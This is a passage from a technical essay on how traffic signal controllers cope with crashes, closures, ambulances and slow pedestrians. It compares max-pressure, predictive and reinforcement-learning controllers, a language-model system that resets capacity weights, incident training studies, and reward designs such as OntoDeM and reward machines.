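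The argument depends on the road being completely closed for longer than the controller plans ahead. If one of two lanes stays open, a green light still moves some of the cars, so the signal affects waiting on both roads. If the road reopens within the planning period, the signal also affects how long the blocked cars wait, but clearing the cross street first is still useful because it leaves more green time for the blocked cars later.

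### The same error in a learned controller

A controller trained by reinforcement learning is not given a saturation flow, but its value estimate implicitly contains one. In training on open roads, when 40 cars were queued, 30 seconds of green let about 15 go while five arrived, so the queue fell to 30. With the road shut, no cars leave and the queue grows to 45. The controller observes 40 cars at a red light in both cases, so its estimate is the same and it chooses the green that worked in training.

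Some controllers later receive input that hints at a blockage. The one that Kwesiga and colleagues trained, for example, also receives the number of seconds each movement has been green. A long queue after two minutes of green is rare on an open road, so the input does differ from normal. But the network has had little training on such inputs, so its estimates for them are close to guesses.

The error is also harder to correct in a neural network than in max-pressure control, where each movement has a single discharge rate that an engineer can set to zero. The network encodes discharge rates across thousands of parameters, which also encode everything else it has learned. The controller's operators therefore have to add an input for closures and train the network to use it, or switch to a controller with an explicit traffic model.

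Training on incidents may not make up for the missing input. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, trained several controllers in simulations with blocked lanes. They report that this training did not improve performance in later incidents when the controllers had no explicit information about them.

### A language model that resets the weights

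When a crash disrupts a junction, a police officer often has to go there and take over the signals. Wei, Wang and Yang built a system to do part of that job. A large language model receives a short description of the incident (its time, location and type) and returns new saturation-flow weights, which a conventional controller uses. The language model never picks a phase itself, because the researchers consider such models too slow and too likely to make errors such as giving green to a blocked approach.

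The two controllers tested with the system were max-pressure and model predictive control. Model predictive control simulates traffic a short time ahead, finds the plan that minimises its objective, carries out the first step and then plans again. Its traffic model includes saturation flow as a parameter.

Before the language model answers, the system searches a small database of past incidents. Each entry links an incident to its effect on traffic, and that effect to a change in the controller's settings. The system searches first for similar incidents and then for similar effects, since a burst pipe and a collision can close the same lane. The database started with six entries, three on accidents and three on road maintenance. These entries differed from the test cases in layout and wording.

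A verifier, which is the same language model with a different prompt, then checks whether the answer changes the capacity in the right direction, by a large enough amount, and for the right lanes. The system stores the verdict and reasons in the database with the case, so they are available the next time something similar happens.

Wei, Wang and Yang tested this at one simulated junction over an hour of morning traffic. In the heavy setting, traffic needed 93% of the available green time before allowing for yellow lights. The moderate setting had 60% as many vehicles. The accident closed every lane of one approach, and the maintenance closed part of one. The table shows average delay per vehicle in seconds.

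| Incident and traffic | Max-pressure, usual weights | Max-pressure, new weights | Predictive control, usual weights | Predictive control, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, heavy | 305.51 | 232.33 | 215.88 | 185.28 |
| Accident, moderate | 213.43 | 177.88 | 197.56 | 166.22 |
| Maintenance, heavy | 140.19 | 134.67 | 135.88 | 121.62 |
| Maintenance, moderate | 28.54 | 25.90 | 54.84 | 49.49 |

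Delay fell by 14% to 24% after the accident and by 4% to 10% during maintenance. This view predicts smaller gains during maintenance, because the usual weights are less wrong when part of the approach is still open. Delay after the accident stayed high even with the new weights, probably because the vehicles behind the crash had to wait whatever the signal did. Plots of the vehicles' paths show much less congestion on the open approaches.

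Partly corrected weights helped less. Without the database, the language model reduced delay in the heavy accident case only to 262.81 seconds. In one worked example, it gave a closed lane a weight of 0.5, while with the database it chose zero. Halving the blocked weight in the 40-car example leaves the blocked street with a pressure of 36,000 against 27,000 for the cross street, so the green still goes to cars that cannot move. The pressures become equal a minute later, when the blocked queue is 50 cars and the cross street's is 25. After that the cross street gets some green, but its queue stays at about half the length of the blocked one and keeps growing with it. Poor corrections could also increase delay. In moderate traffic during maintenance, predictive control with weights from the language model alone had delays of up to 59.75 seconds, compared with 54.84 for the usual weights.

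These results are stronger evidence for correcting the weights than for using a language model to do it. With the database, the two models tested, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, produced identical delays, presumably because they set the same weights. A simple rule that set the weight of any closed lane to zero might have worked as well, but the experiment did not test one.

The setting was also favourable. The junction had no neighbours, so a queue could not block another junction upstream. The system received a description of the incident, which the controllers with the usual weights did not. Wei, Wang and Yang expect cameras or drivers' reports to supply such descriptions in practice, but they did not test the system with late or mistaken ones.

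### Ambulances and slow pedestrians

The same study included two incidents that were not in the database. In one, ten ambulances passed through the junction during the hour. With max-pressure control in heavy traffic, their average delay was 97.6 seconds under the usual weights. With DeepSeek-V3 it fell to 5.2 seconds on the first encounter and to zero on the second, when the verifier's feedback was available. With GPT-4o it fell to 71.0 seconds on the first encounter and 6.3 on the second.

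In the other case, elderly pedestrians crossed at 0.7 metres per second, while other people walked at 1.3. Under max-pressure with the usual weights, only 30% of the elderly pedestrians finished crossing before the green ended. On the second encounter, 99% finished in time with either language model.

These improvements are larger than those for the accident, but they do not support the same view. An ambulance does not change how fast its lane discharges. Under the verifier's rule, a lane's capacity should still go up when the lane has priority, so in that case "capacity" no longer describes the road.

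In the earlier example of one ambulance against twelve cars, max-pressure serves the ambulance first only if its lane has a weight above 12 × 1,800 = 21,600 vehicles an hour, or six vehicles a second. This is absurd as a discharge rate but reasonable as a priority, because it counts the ambulance as more than twelve cars. Raising the weight therefore changes the objective, even if the weight is still called a discharge rate.

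Max-pressure control multiplies each lane's queue by a weight, so doubling the weight has the same effect whether it means that cars leave twice as fast or matter twice as much. Predictive control keeps the two separate, with priorities in its cost function and discharge rates in its traffic model. Raising the discharge rate to help an ambulance makes the model predict departures that will not happen, and the planner could end the green too early because the simulated queue has already cleared. This was not a serious problem in the experiment, where ambulance delay under predictive control in heavy traffic fell from 50.4 seconds to 1.9 with DeepSeek-V3 and 5.4 with GPT-4o on the second encounter.

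The zero weight after the crash is a correct measurement of the closed lane, although someone could object that it also changes priorities by deciding that the blocked drivers don't count. Someone counting departures during green would find none in that lane. In the ambulance's lane they would count about 1,800 an hour, as on any other day, so changing that lane's weight would be a change of priorities.

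The pedestrian case only partly fits this view. The junction's minimum green of 30 seconds was based on a walking speed of 1.3 metres per second, and at 0.7 the crossing takes nearly twice as long. Correcting the speed and lengthening the minimum green to match would fix a factual error. But the system could change only the weights of traffic lanes, so it presumably lengthened the crossing time by raising the weights of lanes that had green at the same time, although those lanes were discharging no faster than before.

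### A test that separates the faults

A faulty reward and a faulty picture of the road need different repairs, and an experiment can show which one is causing the problem. Experimenters give the controller correct information about the closure and let it optimise the same reward again until it stops improving. They then ask the people responsible for the road whether the controller's behaviour is still unwanted. The reward needs changing if the problem remains, but otherwise it was adequate for that incident.

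The second step depends on the controller. Max-pressure only has to recalculate its formula, and predictive control only has to plan again. A learned controller needs an input for the closure and further training in a simulation with the road closed, because it can't make use of a new input until it has been trained to.

Applied to the examples so far, the test gives these results:

| Example | Behaviour with correct information | Fault |
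|---|---|---|
| 40 cars behind a crash at the stop line | Serves the cross street | Picture of the road |
| Tow truck on its way to the crash, waiting counted across the network | Sends the truck through first | Picture of the road |
| One ambulance against twelve cars | Still serves the ambulance last | Reward |
| Street shut at its far end, waiting counted only up to the stop line | Still fills the street | Reward |

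A partial closure is harder to classify. In the earlier example, a crash left westbound traffic needing 50% of the green while the cross street needed 55%. Suppose the cross street discharges 3,600 vehicles per hour of green and the westbound approach 1,800. Moving one percentage point of green to the westbound side lets 18 more vehicles an hour through there and holds back 36 on the cross street. With perfect information, a controller that minimises total waiting therefore gives the cross street its full 55%, and the westbound drivers bear the whole shortfall. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the city wants the least total delay or wants to share the delay, so the test can't classify the closure until someone has made that choice.

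Detectors can also make it hard to test whether a controller's information or its objective is at fault. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) simulates 21 junctions in Ingolstadt, where the stop-line lanes have a median length of only 24 metres. Detectors that cover just these lanes miss any queue further back, and a controller that minimises the measured queue may hold cars where no detector counts them. Adding counts from further upstream to max-pressure control reduced average travel time from 309.5 to 268.2 seconds. But the new counts went into the pressure formula, so they widened the controller's objective as well as improving its information.

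Another experiment in that study tests this view more directly. The main controller planned ahead using a neural-network traffic model trained on simulated incidents. Nguyen and colleagues replaced this model with a conventional one, calibrated on the same training runs, and kept the measurements, objective and planning method the same. In Ingolstadt, travel time rose by 31%. A more detailed conventional model that included spillback did no better, with a 34% increase. On a regular grid of 16 junctions, the increase was only 3.3 seconds.

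The quality of the traffic model can therefore make a large difference even if the objective stays the same. It is unclear how much of that difference is due to incidents, because the researchers did no incident-free runs in Ingolstadt.

They also withheld information about incidents from the main controller, which made surprisingly little difference. Travel time rose by 2.1 seconds on the grid, with no clear effect in Ingolstadt. Most of the increase on the grid came from a scenario with a full closure that lasted until the end of the run. That scenario accounted for three of the fifteen runs, so travel time there may have risen by around ten seconds, on trips that averaged about 208 seconds.

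One likely reason is that this controller used a series of recent measurements and replanned every ten seconds. A queue that failed to shrink on green would show up in those measurements within a few decisions, even if nobody had reported a crash.

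## The view that controllers should be trained on incidents

Some researchers argue that controllers handle crashes and closures badly because they were trained only on open roads, and recommend adding these incidents to the simulator. In their view, the reward can stay the same because drivers stuck near a crash still add to total delay. A controller that wastes green time on a blocked lane therefore collects lower rewards, and its value estimates shift until it stops. The designer doesn't have to work out in advance how the controller should respond to a crash. A simulator can also produce thousands of crashes for training without staging any on real streets.

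### A two-hour blockage at one junction

Early support came from Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*. They simulated a four-way junction with four lanes on each approach, and took the demand from detectors at a real junction with the same layout, between 7 and 11 on a weekday morning. Every ten seconds the controller picks one of four phases. It observes eight numbers: for each phase, the longest queue among the lanes it serves, and the time since it last had green. The reward penalises any growth since the last decision in

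$$\sum_{p} \left(\max_{l \in p} q_l\right)^2$$

where $q_l$ is the queue in lane $l$ and $p$ runs over the phases. Because of the square, long queues count for more. Growth from 5 cars to 6 adds 11 to the sum, and growth from 20 to 21 adds 41.

Rodrigues and Azevedo tested two incidents, each lasting for the middle two hours of a four-hour run. In one, traffic from the east stops arriving, as if the road were blocked further back. The junction then has less traffic to handle, and average travel time under actuated control fell from 299.1 seconds to 226.9, so this test is weak evidence of how well a controller copes with a crash. In the other, a crash blocks 50 metres of the left-most lanes on the eastern approach, and passing drivers slow down. Average travel times in seconds were as follows.

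| Controller | Ordinary morning | Blocked lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 341.2 | 394.6 |
| Actuated | 299.1 | 321.8 |
| Learned, with practice in the same conditions | 200.4 | 250.1 |

A controller trained only on ordinary mornings did much worse at the blocked junction, and in extreme cases travel times almost tripled. Rodrigues and Azevedo concluded that controllers must be trained on incidents to be robust to them.

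The test favoured the controller, though. The crash was on the same approach and at the same time in every run, so crash conditions made up half of the traffic in training. The figures also come from the last 30 training runs, so the controller was tested on the same crash it had been trained on. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to handle one particular blockage with an ordinary queue-based reward, but not that it can handle blockages absent from its training, as a city would need.

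### Two random incidents an hour

Six years later, both researchers were on the team that built T-REX, a version of the SUMO simulator that includes incidents. Nguyen and colleagues used it for their 2025 robustness study, which covers a 16-junction grid and four real road networks from Cologne and Ingolstadt, with 3 to 21 junctions each. Every run simulates an hour of traffic. Runs with incidents have two, at random places and times, and each blocks anything from one lane to the whole road. Incident durations follow real records and average about 34 minutes.

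Earlier studies mostly confined the effects of an incident to one junction or road. T-REX lets them spread, because drivers can change route once they know about the incident. They might hear about it on the radio, read a roadside sign, find it online or notice their own delay. If source $i$ reaches a driver with probability $P_i$, the chance that the driver knows is

$$P_{\text{aware}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - P_i)$$

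An informed driver is more likely to switch route when the expected saving is larger. Drivers who stay on the road brake when they come within stopping distance of the crash, about 63 metres at 50 km/h, and pass it at roughly 8 km/h. They also move out of the blocked lane early, and drivers alongside make room. Nguyen and colleagues had to assume most of the figures for how drivers hear about incidents, because they had no measurements.

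They compared four learned methods, which differ in nearly every respect.

| Method | Organisation | Main observations at each junction | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDQN | Each junction learns its own estimates of the return from each phase | Moving and stopped vehicles, waiting times and speeds in each lane | Reduction in accumulated delay |
| IPPO | As IDQN, but with proximal policy optimisation | Same as IDQN | Same as IDQN |
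| MPLight | All junctions share one neural network | Pressure of each movement | Pressure, with a minus sign |
| FMA2C | Regional managers set goals for the junctions | Approaching vehicles and the first vehicle's wait in each lane, plus neighbours' data | Penalty for congestion and waiting; managers are rewarded for traffic flow through their region |

The rule-based controllers were fixed timing, random choice, max-pressure and a greedy rule that gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles.

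In the first experiment, each learned method trained from scratch, once in normal traffic and once with incidents. The table shows average travel time in seconds for four of the networks, with the figure for normal traffic first. For the learned methods, each figure is the average over the best stretch of training.

| Controller | Grid | Cologne corridor | Cologne region | Ingolstadt region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
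| IDQN | 145.79 → 191.92 | 91.60 → 150.16 | 86.37 → 101.60 | 242.88 → 263.05 |
| IPPO | 223.95 → 271.16 | 114.53 → 189.66 | 110.78 → 178.36 | 310.40 → 337.09 |
| MPLight | 160.38 → 187.01 | 111.00 → 178.74 | 99.27 → 107.34 | 284.65 → 306.57 |
| FMA2C | 215.75 → 234.10 | 88.35 → 126.96 | 98.12 → 109.07 | 252.65 → 281.96 |
| Greedy rule | 145.41 → 160.78 | 135.07 → 157.74 | 84.89 → 93.29 | 301.70 → 334.42 |
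| Max-pressure | 160.14 → 181.75 | 128.94 → 190.10 | 91.77 → 107.97 | 551.37 → 550.81 |
| Fixed timing | 204.51 → 214.07 | 76.23 → 116.94 | 114.51 → 128.91 | 295.22 → 309.06 |

On the grid, IDQN and the greedy rule performed about equally well in normal traffic. With incidents, IDQN was 31 seconds slower than the greedy rule, even though it was trained on incidents throughout. In three of the four networks, a rule without learning had the shortest travel time during incidents. Those rules also had the shortest travel times in normal traffic, though only by a second or two in two of the networks. Learned control was clearly better only in the Ingolstadt region, the largest and most irregular network, where IDQN was 46 seconds faster than fixed timing.

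Nguyen and colleagues also measured how smoothly the learning went. Their learning stability index takes the change in average travel time from each training run to the next, squares it, and averages the squares over all $n$ runs:

$$\text{LSI} = \frac{(x_1 - x_0)^2 + (x_2 - x_1)^2 + \dots + (x_n - x_{n-1})^2}{n}$$

Here $x_k$ is the travel time in run $k$, and a lower index means steadier learning. IDQN's index on the grid rose from 7.33 in normal traffic to 814.66 with incidents. The square root of the index gives the typical change in travel time from one run to the next, which grew from under 3 seconds to about 29.

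Most of that rise probably comes from the incidents themselves. Successive runs have different crashes, so travel time would vary even if the controller never changed. Max-pressure, which doesn't learn, had a spread of ±19.68 seconds across test runs with incidents on the grid. If that is a standard deviation and the runs are independent, the expected squared difference between successive runs is 2 × 19.68², or about 775, so a controller that learned nothing would score almost as badly as IDQN did.

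IPPO gives better evidence of unstable learning. Its travel time at the end of training was nearly six times its best with incidents on the grid, but it was also about three times its best in normal traffic, so incidents made an existing problem worse.

### From normal traffic to incidents

In the second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues froze the policies and tested them in conditions they might not have trained in. They left out IPPO because it had overfitted in training. Their performance degradation index is the relative increase in travel time between the training environment $G$ and the test environment $G'$:

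$$\text{PDI} = \frac{I_{G'} - I_G}{I_G}$$

On the grid, trips under IDQN averaged 146.08 seconds in normal training and 234.57 seconds in tests with incidents, a 61% increase, so its index was 0.61. The index was 0.24 for FMA2C and 0.20 for MPLight. However, incidents lengthen trips under any controller, and trips under max-pressure, a rule that isn't trained, took 20% longer in the same tests. MPLight's trips therefore lengthened no more than max-pressure's, and about a third of IDQN's increase would have happened anyway.

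A third experiment let the controllers keep learning after the incidents began. On the grid, IDQN's travel time rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400, while MPLight's rose by about 60 seconds and FMA2C's by about 25. IDQN's increase was much larger than with its frozen policy, which suggests that continued learning caused some of it. In the Ingolstadt region, FMA2C did adapt, settling at 303.07 seconds compared with 334.42 for the greedy rule, although fixed timing achieved 309.06 there without sensors.

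### Practice that often did not help

The second experiment also allows a direct test of whether training on incidents helps. The next table covers only tests with incidents. Each cell gives the average travel time in seconds, first for a policy trained in normal traffic and then for one trained with incidents.

| Network | IDQN | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 234.6 / 239.0 | 192.0 / 179.3 | 269.4 / 252.3 |
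| Cologne corridor | 214.9 / 260.1 | 218.1 / 248.0 | 247.9 / 197.5 |
| Cologne region | 153.3 / 146.4 | 129.3 / 223.5 | 292.3 / 224.0 |
| Ingolstadt corridor | 184.6 / 173.6 | 153.2 / 174.1 | 189.4 / 208.5 |
| Ingolstadt region | 284.9 / 453.2 | 515.2 / 555.6 | 366.1 / 334.3 |

Policies trained without incidents did better than those trained with them in 8 of the 15 comparisons. That is about what chance would produce, so training on incidents had no consistent benefit, but the result doesn't show that it generally does harm. The effect also varied by method, as incident training helped FMA2C in four of the five networks and hurt MPLight in four of the five.

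Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the policies overfitted to the incidents they trained on. This is plausible given how few incidents IDQN trained on. Its 100 training runs contained 200 incidents, spread over the 64 approaches to the grid's 16 junctions, so each approach had about three at most, each with its own position, length and number of blocked lanes. A junction's policy could easily learn what worked for those few and then apply it to incidents where it doesn't work. If this is the explanation, training on more incidents, and more varied ones, should fix the problem, and the case for training on incidents would still hold.

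A more mundane explanation may also lie in how Nguyen and colleagues selected policies. They tested the policy from each method's best ten consecutive training runs. When incidents are random, a low average over ten runs may mean only that the crashes were mild, so the selection could have picked lucky policies over good ones. This is much less likely in normal traffic, where runs hardly vary.

The most serious objection is that nobody told the controllers an incident was under way. Suppose a two-lane road releases one car a second and a single-lane cross street releases one every two seconds, with long queues on both. Twenty seconds of green clears 20 cars from the main road or 10 from the cross street. If a crash has blocked the main road, the same green clears none there and still clears 10 from the cross street. Now suppose that the controller can't tell the two situations apart, and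 that the road is blocked in a fraction $p$ of the cases that look like this. On average, green for the main road clears

$$20(1-p)$$

cars. That is better than 10 as long as $p$ is below one half. If $p$ is 5%, the best possible policy gives the main road the green every time, just as it would have done with no incidents in training. Adding more crashes to the training makes no difference to this choice until blocked roads outnumber open ones. After that the policy starts to withhold green from roads that are perfectly clear.

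This may also explain why the 2019 experiment went so well. The blockage was in place for half of every run, always on the same approach. The controller's inputs also included the time since each phase's last green, which helped because a long queue just after a green can indicate a blockage.

The objection doesn't prove that controllers need incident reports. The planning controller that Nguyen and colleagues tested in 2026 performed almost as well without them, and a learned controller might too if it had some memory of how queues have moved. But neither the 2025 study nor the 2026 one gave its reinforcement-learning controllers an incident input, so the team hasn't tested whether training on incidents works when the controller has that information.

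The 2026 study repeated the comparison between training with and without incidents and added a fifth method, CoSLight, in which each junction learns which other junctions to consider. These are average travel times in seconds, mostly in runs with incidents.

| Method | Grid, trained without | Grid, trained with | Ingolstadt region, trained without | Ingolstadt region, trained with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
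| IDQN | 204.1 | 397.2 | 450.7 | 315.2 |
| MPLight | 172.7 | 168.6 | 335.6 | 366.2 |
| IPPO | 181.7 | 708.5 | 320.8 | 319.1 |
| FMA2C | 222.3 | 230.6 | 348.4 | 318.1 |
| CoSLight | 197.9 | 234.7 | 615.0 | 474.2 |

Training on incidents made four of the five methods worse on the grid, and IPPO's travel time nearly quadrupled. The random incidents seem to have made the rewards too erratic to learn from. Overfitting explains the results less well, because an overfitted policy does well in training and badly in tests, whereas IDQN and IPPO got worse during training.

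In Ingolstadt, training on incidents helped three methods and made no real difference to IPPO. FMA2C improved there because more vehicles got into the network. It left 87 fewer vehicles per run waiting outside, but the vehicles inside travelled no faster.

IDQN's results in the Ingolstadt region are a reason for caution about all of these numbers. Training on incidents raised its travel time from 285 to 453 seconds in the 2025 tests but cut it from 451 to 315 seconds in 2026, even though the method, road network and research team were the same. Each comparison uses a single policy per training condition, so random variation between training runs may matter more than whether the training included crashes.

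### Training on the hardest cases

If controllers learn so little from random incidents, designers can choose the training conditions more deliberately. One option is domain randomisation, in which every run has different settings so that the policy can't depend on any one of them. In their benchmark, Al Rafi and colleagues draw new values in each run for how hard drivers accelerate and brake, how closely they follow and how long their vehicles are. In another version, they forbid between 20% and 45% of the signal's usual phase changes in each run.

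Another option is to concentrate on whatever the controller does worst. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, set up eight demand scenarios on a nine-junction grid modelled on central Athens. They estimated which mixtures of scenarios were hardest for an existing controller and trained it further on those. The aim of this kind of training is a policy $\pi$ that solves

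$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\,\sum_k w_k\,J_k(\pi)$$

where $J_k(\pi)$ is the return in scenario $k$ and the weights $w_k$ describe the mixture. In the worst scenario, queues were up to 51% shorter after the extra training.

The hardest mixture changes as the controller improves, so Pei, Borger and colleagues (2026) kept updating the mixture during training in a follow-up paper, *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*. They tested four learning algorithms on a larger grid and on part of Monaco's road network, without changing the reward. With proximal policy optimisation, the worst-case queue in Monaco fell by 74.39%.

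This is the best evidence that better training can improve a controller without a change to its reward, but it has two weaknesses. First, the average queue in Monaco fell by 75.45%, slightly more than the worst-case queue. The original controller was therefore probably poor even in typical conditions, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from training on hard cases. Second, although Pei and colleagues mention incidents as a reason for wanting robust signals, their scenarios vary only the demand and keep every road open.

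Worst-case training would still leave the controller unable to tell whether a road is blocked. In the earlier example, green for the main road clears 20 cars if the road is open and none if it is blocked, so its worst case is zero. Green for the cross street clears 10 either way. A controller trained for the worst case would always choose the cross street, and on every ordinary day it would clear 10 fewer cars than it could have. With an input for closures, it could make the right choice in both situations.

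Designers also have no good way to check whether the crashes used in training are similar enough to the next real one. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to measuring such differences in learned traffic control. Test results offer some reassurance about changes in demand. The controller that Kwesiga and colleagues tested under varied demand had 11–32% less delay than actuated control, depending on the movement.

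### Whether the reward can really stay the same

T-REX can't show how much the reward contributes to the poor results, because method, observation and reward vary together. MPLight and FMA2C each differ from IDQN in all three. Only IDQN and IPPO share both a reward and an observation, and their results on the grid with incidents still differed by 79 seconds. Together, the learning algorithm and the amount of training it received can therefore make a bigger difference than any the experiment could attribute to the reward.

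A study of broken traffic lights comes closer to an answer. In Yang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *MalLight*, the signals at one or more junctions go dark, drivers there have to sort themselves out, and sometimes they collide. The surrounding signals still work, and they can help by holding some traffic back. An ordinary reward discourages this, because a junction that holds cars back lengthens its own queues. So the reward for junction $i$ becomes

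$$r_i = -P_i - \sum_{j \in M} w_{ij} P_j$$

where $P_i$ is the junction's own pressure, $M$ is the set of broken junctions and the weight $w_{ij}$ generally shrinks with distance. Each controller also receives data on the traffic at the broken junctions.

Yang and colleagues then removed the added reward but kept the data. The table shows how much traffic the broken junctions lost compared with a normal hour.

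| Version | Hangzhou | Manhattan | Synthetic grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 13% | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Simpler method of sharing data | 18.8% | 9.9% | 20.3% |
| No added reward | 30.9% | 16.1% | 27.4% |

Without the added reward, losses more than doubled in all three networks. The controllers had information about the breakdown, but acting on it did not increase their reward. As in the full-street example, the reward was too narrow, so more training would only have made the controllers better at managing their own queues.

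The measure does favour the new reward, which was designed to relieve the broken junctions. The benefit was much smaller across the whole Hangzhou network. With the signal out, drivers completed 4,416 trips in the hour under the full system and 4,370 under the best competing controller.

In *Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning Toward Enhanced Resilience*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also changed the reward. They trained signal controllers on networks where some roads had lost 25%, 50% or 75% of their capacity. Unlike those in T-REX, the controllers observed each road's capacity as well as its traffic. The new reward is based on the accumulated gap between the network's performance and its normal level, so it penalises both a deep loss and a slow recovery. Simulated drivers adjust their routes and departure times from one round to the next, so the results are more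 relevant to a long closure than to a crash cleared within an hour.

AlphaGalileo reports a comparison that separates the effect of the training from that of the reward. In a severe disruption at a five-way junction, the accumulated gap was 4.71 with the new reward and 5.55 with a reward based only on total travel cost. The scoring favoured the new reward, because the experimenters measured both controllers on the quantity it was built from. The best conventional strategy had a gap of about 6.2, calculated from the new reward's reported 23.8% improvement over it. The controller with the ordinary travel-cost reward therefore still beat conventional control by about 10%, and changing the reward raised the improvement to 24%.

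## The view that the reward should be rewritten during the incident

A reward fixed before training has to suit all traffic conditions, but the Manchester tests with pedestrian crossings showed that weights that work in normal traffic can fail once the road fills up. One response is to let the reward change with the conditions. Ghanadbashi, whose thesis criticises waiting-time rewards, argues that nobody can list in advance all the goals a controller will need on a changing road that it only partly observes, so it should be able to switch goals, or make a new one, during the event.

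The thesis's model for doing this is OntoDeM, short for ontology-enhanced decision-making model. An ontology is a formal map of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. In the traffic ontology, a road consists of lanes, a vehicle is on a lane, and a signal regulates a road. Concepts have importance weights, with ambulances at the top and ordinary cars near the bottom. The program also uses if-then rules to infer facts that its sensors don't supply. Under one rule, a road is congested if a vehicle on it is stationary. As printed, that rule would count a road as congested whenever a car stopped at a red light, so a working version presumably needs a minimum queue.

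### Three triggers

At each decision, the controller checks for three signs of an unforeseen situation, any of which is enough:

- The reward is outside a preset range.
- The state has changed by more than a preset amount since the last decision.
- An important concept has appeared, such as an ambulance, or the combined importance of everything observed is higher than the controller has met under its current goal.

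For the second sign, the controller reduces each state $s_t$ to a single number $m(s_t)$ and computes

$$D_t = |m(s_t) - m(s_{t-1})|$$

An ambulance sets off the third trigger as soon as the controller detects it, but a crash may not cause a sudden jump. Suppose ten cars a minute arrive on a blocked single-lane approach, the controller makes a decision every five seconds, and $m$ is the length of that queue. The queue grows by less than one car between decisions. An ordinary green shortens it by nearly two cars in the same time, so if the threshold were low enough for the crash to set off the trigger, every green light would set it off too. The reward will eventually leave its normal range, but it may also do so in a heavy rush hour. Ghanadbashi lists the choice of thresholds among the main difficulties of the method.

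Once a trigger fires, the controller searches its stored rules, each of which pairs a situation with a goal, for one that matches. If two match, the importance weights or the operator's preferences decide between them. Semiconductor Digest describes a simpler controller of this kind, which aims for high throughput at peak hours and low delay in light traffic. After a crash it would presumably switch to throughput, which favours whichever approach still discharges fastest, so the drivers behind the crash could wait even longer.

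### A reward for staying the same

If no stored goal fits, OntoDeM makes a new one with the reward

$$R'_t = \frac{1}{D_t}$$

This reward is higher when the state changes less. Ghanadbashi intends it to bring traffic back to a familiar condition. But the formula compares the current state with the one immediately before it, and a few seconds after a crash, both states include the crash.

Suppose the crash has raised the number of standing cars, $m$, from 10 to 40. The table compares the formula with a version that uses the last state before the crash.

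| Next step | Standing cars | Reward against previous state | Reward against pre-crash state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam grows slowly | 40 → 41 | 1 | 0.032 |
| Nothing moves | 40 → 40 | 1/0 (unlimited) | 0.033 |
| Jam clears slowly | 40 → 39 | 1 | 0.034 |
| Jam clears quickly | 40 → 30 | 0.1 | 0.050 |

Ghanadbashi's formula gives standing gridlock the best score and quick recovery the worst. It scores a jam that grows by one car the same as a jam that shrinks by one. The pre-crash version ranks these four outcomes correctly, but somebody would have to choose the reference state, and traffic may be unable to return to it until the road reopens.

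A defender could reply that OntoDeM combines this reward with the original one. Ghanadbashi leaves the form of the combination to domain experts and gives an example in which the new reward takes priority. Gridlock would still score highest under that combination.

Adding the two rewards might avoid the problem, but the controller's behaviour in a jam could then depend on the minimum value of $D_t$, a constant the programmer added to prevent division by zero. If the original reward is minus the number of standing cars, quick recovery scores −30 + 0.1 = −29.9. With a minimum of 1, gridlock scores −40 + 1 = −39, so quick recovery scores higher. With a minimum of 0.01, gridlock scores higher, at −40 + 100 = 60.

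Ghanadbashi's own traffic experiment defined the new goal differently. On a congested road, the controller tried to maximise the vehicles' position coordinates, that is, to move them forward. Gridlock scores badly on this measure, so the experiment avoided the flaw in the formula. The measure could still fail on a street that a crash has shut at its far end, because cars entering the street move forward before they stop.

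### A bonus for important vehicles

OntoDeM can also keep the original reward and add a bonus to it. The bonus is the efficiency of an action $a$:

$$e(a) = \frac{\sum_u w_u\, y_u(a)}{\sum_u w_u\, x_u}$$

Here $x_u$ is a quantity the controller observes before acting, such as a vehicle's waiting time; $y_u(a)$ is how much action $a$ changes it; and $w_u$ is its importance weight.

In the earlier example, twelve cars are waiting on the main road and one ambulance on the side street. Suppose each vehicle has waited ten seconds, the ambulance has a weight of 20, and each car has a weight of 1. The denominator is 20 × 10 + 12 × 10 = 320. Serving the ambulance earns a bonus of 200 ÷ 320 = 0.625, and serving the cars earns 0.375.

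The bonus is higher for serving the ambulance first, but doing so adds 240 vehicle-seconds of waiting, compared with 20 for serving the cars first. If the original reward counts vehicle-seconds directly, the cars go first, because the 0.25 difference in bonus is too small to change the choice. If the waiting is divided by 1,000, the ambulance goes first, with a total reward of 0.385 against 0.355 for the cars. The designer therefore still has to find the right weighting in advance, even though the bonus changes with the traffic.

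### Reward machines

OntoDeM's remaining method for changing a reward uses a reward machine. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) introduced these machines as a way to specify rewards that depend on what has already happened. Each state of the machine determines which reward function applies, and events move the machine from one state to another.

For a traffic signal, the machine might start in an "open" state that rewards low total waiting. A report of a closure moves it to a "closed" state, which also penalises each car that a green light sends towards the blocked street. When the road reopens, the machine returns to the first state. The machine also serves as a memory, because a controller that receives its state as an input can respond differently to identical detector readings depending on whether anybody has reported a closure.

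Most learning programs receive only the number that the reward function produces. Toro Icarte and Klassen also give the program the function's structure, so it can learn more from each experience. For example, after a decision in the open state, it can work out what the same events would have earned in the closed state. In their experiments, this made learning faster and produced better policies. It would help less with a crash, because the program can use experience on an open road to calculate the closed-state reward, but not to learn how traffic moves when the road is closed.

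A designer normally writes the machine's states in advance. Ghanadbashi's controller adds them as it goes, in four steps:

1. It finds the concept in the ontology that best covers its current observation. If that concept is new to the machine, it becomes an event that leads to a new state.
2. It looks up whether the ontology marks each observed property as good, bad or neutral, and what limits apply. Waiting time, for example, is bad.
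3. It creates rewards for increasing the good properties and reducing the bad ones within those limits.
4. It assigns a learner to the new state.

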